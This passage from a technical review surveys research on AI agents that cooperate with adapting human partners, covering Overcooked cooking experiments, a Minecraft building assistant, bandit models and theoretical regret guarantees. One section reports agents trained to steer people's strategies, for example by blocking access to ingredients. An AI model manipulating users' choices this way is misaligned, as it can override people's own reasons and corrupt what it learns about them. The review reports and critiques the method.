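| LILI | Learns from how the previous episode unfolded | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL | Condenses the history of play into a short summary | 63% | 82% |

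*Share of episodes in which each agent and a new adaptive partner delivered a salad.*

The ordinary agents had succeeded about 95% of the time with the hand-written agents. Nested training helped every kind of agent, so the benefit does not depend on one design. But the rows can't be used to rank the designs, because each kind of agent played with adaptive partners of its own kind.

The ordinary agents did badly largely because they had the same training as their new partners. Both had learned to follow a partner that never changes, so each tended to wait for the other. The nested agents had practised with followers and learned to lead. Biswas and colleagues also chose test partners that work poorly with those in the training set, which probably lowered the ordinary agents' results further.

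An agent that never adapts might do at least as well in this kitchen, because the adaptive partners learned to follow such agents. If they manage it about 95% of the time, a hand-written cook that always made tomato salad should match or beat every nested agent in the table. Biswas and colleagues don't include this comparison. They did test the language model GPT-6.1 without training it on the game, giving it ready-made actions such as "chop" and "deliver", and it succeeded 89% of the time. They explain that it could pick a salad and let its partner follow. Success with adaptive partners in this kitchen is therefore weak evidence that an agent adapts.

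### Waiting, leading and probing

Biswas and colleagues count a cook as committed once it picks up an ingredient of the salad that ends up on the plate. The adaptive partners committed after the hand-written agents in 85.5% of episodes. The NestRL agent committed before its adaptive partner in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 23% to 46% for the ordinary agents. When the NestRL agent committed first, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the same salad 84% of the time. In 2021, van Zoelen and colleagues described similar patterns in teams of people and robots, such as waiting for a teammate to act, taking the initiative and following.

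Neither waiting nor leading made success more likely. But these comparisons leave out every episode in which nobody put anything on the plate, including any in which both cooks waited until time ran out. They therefore cannot show how much leading helps by preventing that outcome.

Leading is riskier in a larger kitchen with six salads, because each partner can make only two of them. An agent that always made the same salad would suit a third of the partners. The ordinary agents succeeded in 28% to 41% of episodes and GPT-6.1 in 33%, about the same as an agent that never changed its salad would achieve. NestRL succeeded in 77%, but it was the only design that received nested training for this kitchen, and the others might also have improved with it.

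In the six-salad kitchen, the NestRL agent picks up one ingredient and holds it. The partner typically picks up an ingredient of its own after 12 steps if it can use the one the agent is holding, and after 29 steps if it can't. Biswas and colleagues call this probing and compare it with how teammates signal their intentions in human-robot teams.

Probing rarely leads to success after a wrong first choice. The agent then switched to something its partner could use 61% of the time, and made a salad in 21% of those cases, so only about one wrong first choice in eight ended in success. But the first choice suited the partner in 87% of episodes. An agent that guessed at random in the first of five episodes and remembered the answer for the other four would also be right 87% of the time, because (1/3 + 4)/5 = 0.87. Much of the success may therefore come from remembering the partner. GPT-6.1 also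 improved, from 16% in the first episode to 46% in the fifth.

### Private codes

As a comparison, Biswas and colleagues trained two agents together, which seems a simpler way to give an agent practice with an adaptive partner. These agents succeeded every time with their own training partner, but only 18.75% of the time with agents from other training runs.

Some of this gap comes from the choice of salad. If nine agents were spread evenly over three salads, only a quarter of the pairings between different runs would match two agents that make the same one. But some agents that had settled on the same salad also failed together, so they probably relied on arbitrary details of how their training partner behaved. Nested agents did only 5 to 28 percentage points worse with new partners than with familiar ones. Their new partners could adjust to them, though, while the agents trained together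 were paired with strangers as inflexible as themselves.

Biswas and colleagues also prove that nested training does not produce such private codes. They define a signalling convention as a solution that relies on an arbitrary code and fails with anyone who uses a different solution. The proof assumes that the hand-written agents use no such code, that some policy does as well as possible with every training partner, and that training finds such a policy. An agent trained this way succeeds with partners who use no code, so by definition it uses none itself. The definition and the assumption of perfect training already contain most of the conclusion. The theorem doesn't cover partners outside the training set, including people.

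### Who adapted to whom?

In the human trial by Biswas and colleagues, 25 people each played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and two with PACE, the strongest of the earlier methods. They delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. On a seven-point scale, people rated NestRL's adaptiveness at 4.42 and PACE's at 2.56.

The difference is statistically significant but imprecise. The paper's test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 51 percentage points for NestRL's advantage. The trial also compared NestRL with only one other agent, PACE, which had received only its original training. Nested training raised PACE from 56% to 83% with simulated partners, so people might have done as well with a nested-trained PACE as with NestRL.

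Success rose over the five episodes with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE, and Biswas and colleagues credit this to NestRL adapting to the person. But the people may have adapted instead. They had practised for ten episodes with rule-based agents before the trial and may have learned to follow a partner's lead, in which case an agent that usually commits first would suit them well. Including a partner that always makes the same salad would help separate the two explanations, because if success rose just as much with that partner, the improvement would have to come from the people.

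*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 23 people each played 20 episodes of the original soup game with a self-play agent. The agent's policy never changed, so only the person could adapt. Team scores stayed about the same, but people gradually delivered more of the soups themselves and left more of the other work to the agent. In a separate study, 18 pairs of people steadily improved.

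McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent could do most of the work alone, so any improvement in the person's play barely affected the team's total. Suppose a team delivers six soups in both its first and last episodes, but the person's share rises from two to four. If an assistant had learned from the early episodes that this person mostly fills pots, it would be wrong by the end, and its designers could not detect the error from the score. The agent's behaviour would also have changed, even though its policy had not, because the person left it different work to do.

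The study was meant to demonstrate software for running such experiments. It was small, and the researchers recruited the two groups separately. People who played with the agent sat through a simulated waiting room, as if the website were finding them another player, so some may have believed they were cooking with a person.

### Agents that change their partner

NestRL's partners were simulated. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained agents on recordings of people playing together. They wanted an agent that gets its partner to play better. In one example, a person is well placed to serve the soup but is busy with something else, so the agent puts a plate next to them, and they pick it up and start serving.

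The recordings may never show anybody deliberately leaving a plate near another player to get them to serve a soup. In one game, a player might put a plate down because they have changed their mind about serving. In another, a player might see a plate nearby, pick it up and serve a soup. The learning method gives a high value to situations that led to points, and so to actions that lead to those situations. By joining parts of the two games, the agent can learn that leaving a plate near someone is worthwhile.

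The researchers then changed what earned points. In one task, soups delivered by the human partner were worth double, and in another, soups containing only tomatoes were. A person who plays as if all soups were worth the same will often make the lower-scoring choice, so the agent has a reason to steer them.

To influence people for longer, the researchers add an estimate of the partner's current strategy, z, and model how it changes with the situation s and the agent's action a, written P(z′ | s, a, z). For example, if the agent keeps blocking the way to the onions, the person may give up on onions and keep using tomatoes even when the way is clear. Once the agent detects this, it can stop blocking and do something more useful. Hong and colleagues report that their agents learned to steer people towards better play on new tasks without seeing examples of successful influence, and that they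 changed people's strategies as well as their individual actions.

Unlike the usual training, this approach models how the partner's strategy depends on what the agent does. The recordings also contain real reactions, but to other people. Someone might react differently to a machine that blocked their way, since Dvorak and colleagues found that people trust and cooperate with ChatGPT less than with a person.

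In the tomato task, the agent knows what is valuable and the person may not, which is the reverse of the assistance game. The agent's influence helps the team as long as the agent is right. But if the person had chosen onions because a guest couldn't eat tomatoes, blocking the onions would spoil the meal. An assistant that then inferred the person's taste from what they cooked would conclude that they liked tomatoes, even though it had caused that choice by blocking the onions.

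### Nothing to hide

In the other experiments, both cooks know what earns points and want the same thing. The agent still has to infer its partner's plan, such as which way they will walk or which salad they have started. People may well make such plans easier to infer, for example by picking up a tomato early and standing by the chopping board to show which salad they intend to make. Overcooked is a good test of how two parties settle on a plan, who leads, and whether an agent's training prepares it for a partner whose behaviour changes.

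Skipping a song or refusing an unfair offer can influence what a system learns about a person's wishes. An Overcooked player has little reason to influence the agent this way, because they have no private preferences to teach it or hide from it and nothing to gain by exaggerating. The experiments also don't compare people who know the agent is learning from them with people who don't, so they cannot measure the effect Treiman and colleagues found.

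NestRL's most successful behaviour also depends on the cooks not caring which salad they make. The agent picks a salad, the partner follows, and the episode counts as a success. The score would be just as high if the user had wanted the tomato salad and the agent had led them to make the lettuce one. Biswas and colleagues leave hidden goals like this to future work.

Kumar and Steyvers gave one player a secret goal in their block-moving game, and the same change would work in the salad kitchen. Researchers could pay the person for only one of the three salads, hide which one from the agent, and tell half the participants that the agent will learn from their choices. If those participants picked up their ingredient sooner than the others, or refused more often to help with the wrong salad, the difference would come from knowing that the agent was learning from them. An agent trained only to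 lead would deliver the right salad about a third of the time, unless people found a way to make it follow.

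## Can any assistant be guaranteed to work with a user who adapts?

Unlike the Overcooked agents, an assistant that helps somebody build a house in Minecraft doesn't know what its partner wants, because only the user knows what the house should look like. Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero for this task, the first system to solve an assistance game with a very large number of possible goals. In their theory, the user's policy is fixed. Other researchers have tried to prove what an assistant can achieve when the user is still learning or adapts to the assistant.

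### A house-building assistant

The user and the assistant work in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with ten types of block, including air. The user sees the goal as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only what the user does. Whenever either of them places or breaks a block, a correct action adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 1. There are about 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

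Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, but the resulting assistant built almost nothing. Its reward depended partly on the user's actions, and most of its early guesses about the house were wrong, so it learned to leave blocks alone. They then extended AlphaZero, a program for Go and chess that plans by simulating sequences of moves. AlphaZero is given the rules of its game, but an assistant isn't given the user's next action or the plan of the finished house. The extended version, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action by using a neural network to predict both unknowns and then planning with those predictions. With a simulated user, it built 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the user had to place or break from 200 to 158.

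A good simulated user is essential to this method, so the researchers compared eight human models:

- Two models simply maximised the reward. They built much faster than people do and predicted people's actions badly.
- Three models imitated recordings of five people. They predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best of them for prediction had finished 41% of the house after ten minutes, when real people had finished 80%.
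- Three models combined imitation with planning. They predicted almost as well, and the one the researchers chose had finished 75% after ten minutes.

The researchers' formal definition lets the user's policy depend only on the state and the goal, but their imitation models predicted people better when they also had access to earlier actions. This history improved predictions more in sessions where people built alone than in sessions with a helper, so it probably reflected differences in skill and habit more than reactions to help. People may also build differently when they have help, since a model trained on assisted sessions predicted assisted play slightly better than one trained on solo sessions. However, each model was trained on only nine sessions, and the helper in the assisted sessions was an experienced human player.

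Sixteen people then built the same house five times each, once for practice and then in four conditions in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, an assistant trained to imitate the human helper at 1.7, and the human helper at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. After they broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them. But they built the house only once with it, so they had little time to change how they worked. The study is good evidence that a fixed human model can be enough for a first session, but little evidence about later ones.

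### Can the user ignore the assistant's belief?

Laidlaw and colleagues rely on a theorem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in 2016 for their simpler user policy. The proof uses a hypothetical coordinator who sees everything that both parties see, but not the goal θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the assistant what to do and gives the user a rule that assigns an action to every possible goal. Since θ is the only thing the user knows and the assistant doesn't, the coordinator can forget the history and track only the state and the assistant's belief about θ. The theorem therefore justifies replacing the history with the belief, but not dropping the belief as well.

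An invented example shows what can be lost by dropping it. A user and an assistant cook together for ten rounds, and the kitchen looks the same at the start of each. The user wants either soup every time or salad every time, with equal probability. In each round the user either works, which is worth 1, or points at the soup, which is worth nothing. The assistant then makes one of the dishes, which is worth 2 if it is the one the user wants.

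In the best plan, a user who wants salad always works, and a user who wants soup points in the first round and then works. The assistant is right every time, so the salad user's total is 30 and the soup user's is 29. If the user's policy depends only on the state and the goal, a user who wants soup can't point once and then stop, because neither the state nor the goal has changed. They have to point with the same probability in every round, and even the best probability (about 0.44) gives them a total of only about 23.

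Adding a round counter to the state would solve the problem in this kitchen. In Minecraft, the half-built house already records much of what the assistant has seen, so leaving out the belief may do little harm. Leaving it out is also practical, because the coordinator has to choose an action for every goal, and the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of goals. Malik and colleagues avoided the exponential growth in computation, but the kitchens they solved had only a few recipes.

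Putting the belief back in creates a different problem. The way an action changes the assistant's belief depends on the user's whole policy, including what the user would have done with other goals, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out. A user can take the belief into account only if they know how the assistant interprets them. The 2016 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the two parties agree on their policies before the user learns the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality" and leave open how two independent parties could arrive at compatible policies.

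### Users who are still learning what they like

In the 2019 bandit model by Chan and colleagues, the user doesn't know θ either. The user asks for an arm in each round, the assistant decides which arm to pull, and only the user sees the payoff. The assistant has to work out from the requests alone which arm is best.

Their main positive result is that such a guarantee is possible if the user most often asks for the arm with the best average payoff so far. The assistant keeps trying every arm, but less and less often, and otherwise pulls the arm the user has requested most. These trials keep giving the user new information about arms they had given up on, so the user's averages approach the true values and their requests settle on the best arm. The average loss per round then falls to zero. The scheduled trials also prevent the outcome in which a greedy user and an assistant that copies them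 both settle permanently on the worse arm.

People who learn well alone are not always the easiest to help. A user might repeat an arm after a win and switch at random after a loss. Alone, this user keeps falling behind at a steady rate, because even the best arm sometimes loses and the user then leaves it. But the assistant can infer from each request whether the last pull won, so it can choose as well as if it saw the payoffs. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, this pair scored 3.5 points less in total than always pulling the best arm would have, while the best learner without help scored 3.2 points less.

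The requests have to carry enough information for this to work. Chan and colleagues prove that if the assistant is to pull a wrong arm at most 10% of the time with four arms, the requests must contain at least 0.8 bits about which arm is best. (Naming one of four equally likely arms takes 2 bits.)

The researchers also tested what happens when the assistant has the wrong idea of how the user learns.

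| How the user chooses | Assistant knows this | Assistant assumes "best so far" | Assistant assumes the user already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might be very good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
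| Near-optimal learner | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

*Change in the user's total payoff over 50 rounds, compared with having no assistant.*

An assistant that assumed the user already knew the best arm left four of the five kinds of user worse off than they were with no assistant. In a separate test, an observer with the same assumption inferred the payoffs from a learner's first five choices. For three of the five kinds of learner, the inferred payoffs were a worse guide to the true ones than the prior was.

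Assuming the wrong kind of learning can also hurt. The "best so far" user gained only from an assistant that expected that behaviour. But an assistant trained for this user helped all four weaker learners, so it may be a reasonable default when a designer doesn't know how people learn. All these users were simulated, and Chan and colleagues say finding out how real people learn is an important next step.

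### Partners that no learner can handle

The users in the bandit learn about the arms but follow the same learning rule whatever the assistant does. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, study partners who may respond to the learner in any way. The learner and its partner each choose an action in every round of a game that never ends. The learner knows the payoffs but not the partner's strategy. Its regret is how much more it would have averaged in the long run by repeating the best single action from the start, given how the partner would have responded.

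One obstacle is a partner who never forgives a wrong choice. Suppose matching on tea or on coffee is worth 2 points, a mismatch is worth 0, and the partner can also choose water, which is worth 1 whatever the learner does. One partner chooses tea until the learner first chooses coffee, and then chooses water forever. Another does the same with tea and coffee swapped. The learner doesn't know which partner it has, and its first choice would make one of them switch to water permanently. The best it can do is toss a coin, which earns a long-run average of 1.5 points per round with either partner, while the right choice would earn 2.

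Loftin and Oliehoek then rule out grudges. They require that if the learner commits to one action for good, its long-run average is the same whatever happened before. They prove that even then, no learner can do as well as the best single action with every such partner. The proof uses a game with N actions in which a match is worth 1 and a mismatch nothing. With ten actions, it works as follows:

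- Some learners eventually settle on one action. The partner acts at random until the learner has almost certainly settled, and from then on reliably matches only the action that the learner was least likely to choose. The learner averages at most about 0.2, although that action would have earned 1.
- Other learners never stop switching. The partner predicts how long the learner will stay with its current action and acts at random until just after that. The learner nearly always leaves too early and averages about 0.1, although staying with any action would eventually have earned 1 per round.

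A learner might also decide at random whether to settle, but combining the two strategies still makes it lose at least about 0.32 per round.

No real user behaves like this partner, who knows the learner's algorithm and uses it to be unhelpful. For learners that might or might not settle, the partner may even need to do calculations that no computer can do. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every partner, but it doesn't show that learners usually fail.

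The same difficulty can arise with an ordinary user, though. Suppose a user responds to whatever the assistant has done most often so far. After 100 rounds of tea, the assistant must choose coffee more than 100 times before the user switches to coffee. The longer they have interacted, the longer the assistant needs to find out how well a new action would work. An assistant that tries each action for a fixed number of rounds will eventually give up too early.

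A guarantee is possible again if the assistant can always learn how well a strategy works by trying it for some fixed length of time, whatever happened before. Loftin and Oliehoek call partners who meet this condition flexible, and an algorithm from 2003 has no regret with them in the long run. A user who reacts only to the assistant's last few actions is flexible. The users with limited memory in the model by Nikolaidis and colleagues come close to meeting the condition, but a user who draws on everything they have seen may not meet it.

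Loftin and Oliehoek therefore suggest restricting the partner's reasons for adapting instead of their memory. One possibility is a hierarchy in which some partners never adapt, others adapt to those, and so on for a few levels. NestRL, which worked well with new partners in a small kitchen, was trained on such a hierarchy. However, the 2022 paper does not prove a guarantee for these partners.

### A guarantee that needs both parties

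Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a guarantee in their 2026 paper by prescribing an algorithm for the user as well as the assistant. In each of T rounds, the user learns their current preference and acts, then the assistant sees the action and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. The user's policy assigns an action to each preference, and the assistant's policy assigns a response to each user action. The paper defines assistance regret as

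α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward actually earned)

where α is the fraction of the benchmark that the pair is trying to reach. The guarantee uses α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Without any advance agreement, the regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. If the parties share a code beforehand, it grows no faster than the square root of T. Both rates are slower than T, so the average regret per round goes to zero. If the best fixed pair earned 0.9 per round, the guaranteed average would approach 0.57.

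It can approach this figure very slowly. Halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds without the code and four times as many with it. The bounds also grow with the number of actions. If the user and the assistant have ten actions each, and one ignores logarithms and sets the unknown constants to 1, the bound without the code guarantees nothing until about 600 million rounds have passed, compared with about 100,000 for the bound with it. The algorithms may do much better in practice, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the bounds may grow faster with the number of actions than necessary.

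The assistant also sees the reward after every round, unlike the assistant in the bandit. A music service would need data on how much the listener enjoyed each song, not just whether they played it.

### Why 63%?

The limit exists because it is difficult to choose a good code. Suppose a user has two buttons and six equally likely wishes: tea, coffee, juice, toast, soup and salad. The assistant can bring one of three trays. The first holds tea, coffee and juice, the second holds toast, soup and salad, and the third holds tea, coffee, toast and soup. The assistant's policy assigns a tray to each button, and the user presses the button whose tray has what they want.

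The first two trays together cover all six wishes. An obvious method is to start with the tray that covers the most wishes, the third, and then add whichever tray covers the most of the rest, but this covers only five. Checking every pair is easy with three trays, but with hundreds of trays and dozens of buttons there are far too many combinations to try.

Computer scientists call this the maximum coverage problem. With k buttons, each step of the obvious method closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap is left, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, so the method always reaches at least 63% of the best coverage. In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that guaranteeing any higher fraction is NP-hard, so a fast method for that would also give fast methods for a huge range of problems that appear to have none.

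Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that every coverage problem can be turned into an assistance game like the one with the trays. If a fast pair of learning algorithms could reliably beat 63%, somebody could run them on simulated rounds with random wishes and use the results to solve Feige's problem. Because the simulation involves chance, this would prove that RP = NP, where RP is the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with only one kind of error. Most computer scientists think RP and NP are different.

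The limit applies to algorithms that must be fast in every game. In a small game, or one with a helpful structure, a designer may find the best pair exactly. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, for example, one round of reasoning was enough.

### Dividing the work

The guarantee without a code depends on a lemma that splits the regret into two main parts. Imagine a planner who chooses both policies in each round, before seeing the new preference. The user runs this planner privately and follows the user's half of its plan. The assistant never sees the other half and has to learn it from rewards. The pair's regret is then at most the sum of

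1. the planner's own regret, compared with the best fixed pair, and
2. the reward the assistant loses by not following its half of the plan.

(A small third term covers the unlikely case that the planner changes its plan unusually often.)

Each change of plan gives the assistant a new target, so the second part grows with the number of changes. Tracking regret measures this part by comparing a learner with a target that changes a limited number of times. If the plan stays fixed within each of p periods, the assistant's tracking regret grows roughly as the square root of T × p. If the plan changed every round, p would equal T and the bound would be useless because it would grow in proportion to T. The user's algorithm therefore changes plan only about √T times, so the regret grows roughly as the square root of T × √T, which is T^(3/4). With 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and T^(3/4) is 1,000.

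A guarantee requires the user to be stable and the assistant to adapt quickly. Ordinary algorithms are enough for the assistant. For each user action, it keeps a separate record of how well its responses have worked, and it can adjust when they stop working. It needs to know only its own options and the rewards.

A shared code lets the assistant skip this relearning. Before play begins, the user and assistant agree on a random sequence of actions that means "new plan", and on a way to spell out the assistant's new policy. If each has ten actions to choose from and they play 10,000 rounds, the signal takes 8 actions and the policy takes another 10. During those 18 rounds, the user's actions serve only to communicate. It is an open question whether a pair can reach the faster rate without such an agreement.

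### Would a real user play their part?

The prescribed user does not adapt to the assistant, because their planner uses only past preferences and its own random numbers. The guarantee therefore does not contradict Loftin and Oliehoek's impossibility result, in which the partners all react to the learner. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid such partners by having the user lead and the assistant follow.

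Real users are unlikely to behave like this. The user's algorithm requires them to know the reward for every combination of preference and actions, solve an optimisation problem in each round, and turn the answer into a policy using the same random numbers throughout. People also react to what a machine does, as they did in the cursor experiment by Chasnov and colleagues. A pedagogic user may change their signals whenever they think the assistant has misunderstood, and each change would give the assistant a new target.

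The division of work may still be useful to designers. People often keep habits for a long time, and the assistant's algorithm doesn't depend on why the user's policy stays the same. If a user changes rarely and for reasons unrelated to the assistant, the assistant can still learn to respond well to what they do. But the user's habits may communicate their preferences poorly, and then the 63% guarantee no longer applies.

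### When preferences react to past play

The guarantee also requires that nothing in the game affects the user's later preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show what can go wrong without this condition. In their game, the assistant has to name which of N preferences the user currently has, but there are only N − 1 signals. A fixed code can give a separate signal to every preference except the rarest, so the best pair in hindsight is right in at least (N − 1)/N of the rounds.

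Now suppose an opponent picks each preference after studying the history and working out how likely the user and the assistant are to make each choice. For any signal, the assistant can guess at most one preference with a probability above one half. There are fewer signals than preferences, so at least one preference is never guessed with a probability above one half, whatever the signal. The opponent picks that preference, and the pair is right at most half the time. With ten preferences, the best fixed code would have been right 90% of the time, so the pair loses at least 0.4 per round relative to that code, however long it plays.

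The paper measures this loss against the full benchmark, but the weaker guarantee of 63% of the benchmark can fail too. With five preferences, 63% is just over 0.505 per round, which is more than the pair can earn, and the gap widens with more preferences.

A listener who tires of ballads because a service keeps playing them also has preferences that react to the service's past choices. The listener isn't choosing tastes to defeat the service, so the service might do much better than this proof suggests. But the guarantee no longer applies, and its benchmark is harder to interpret, because the best fixed pair in hindsight is judged by the preferences the listener actually had, and a different pair might have led to different preferences.
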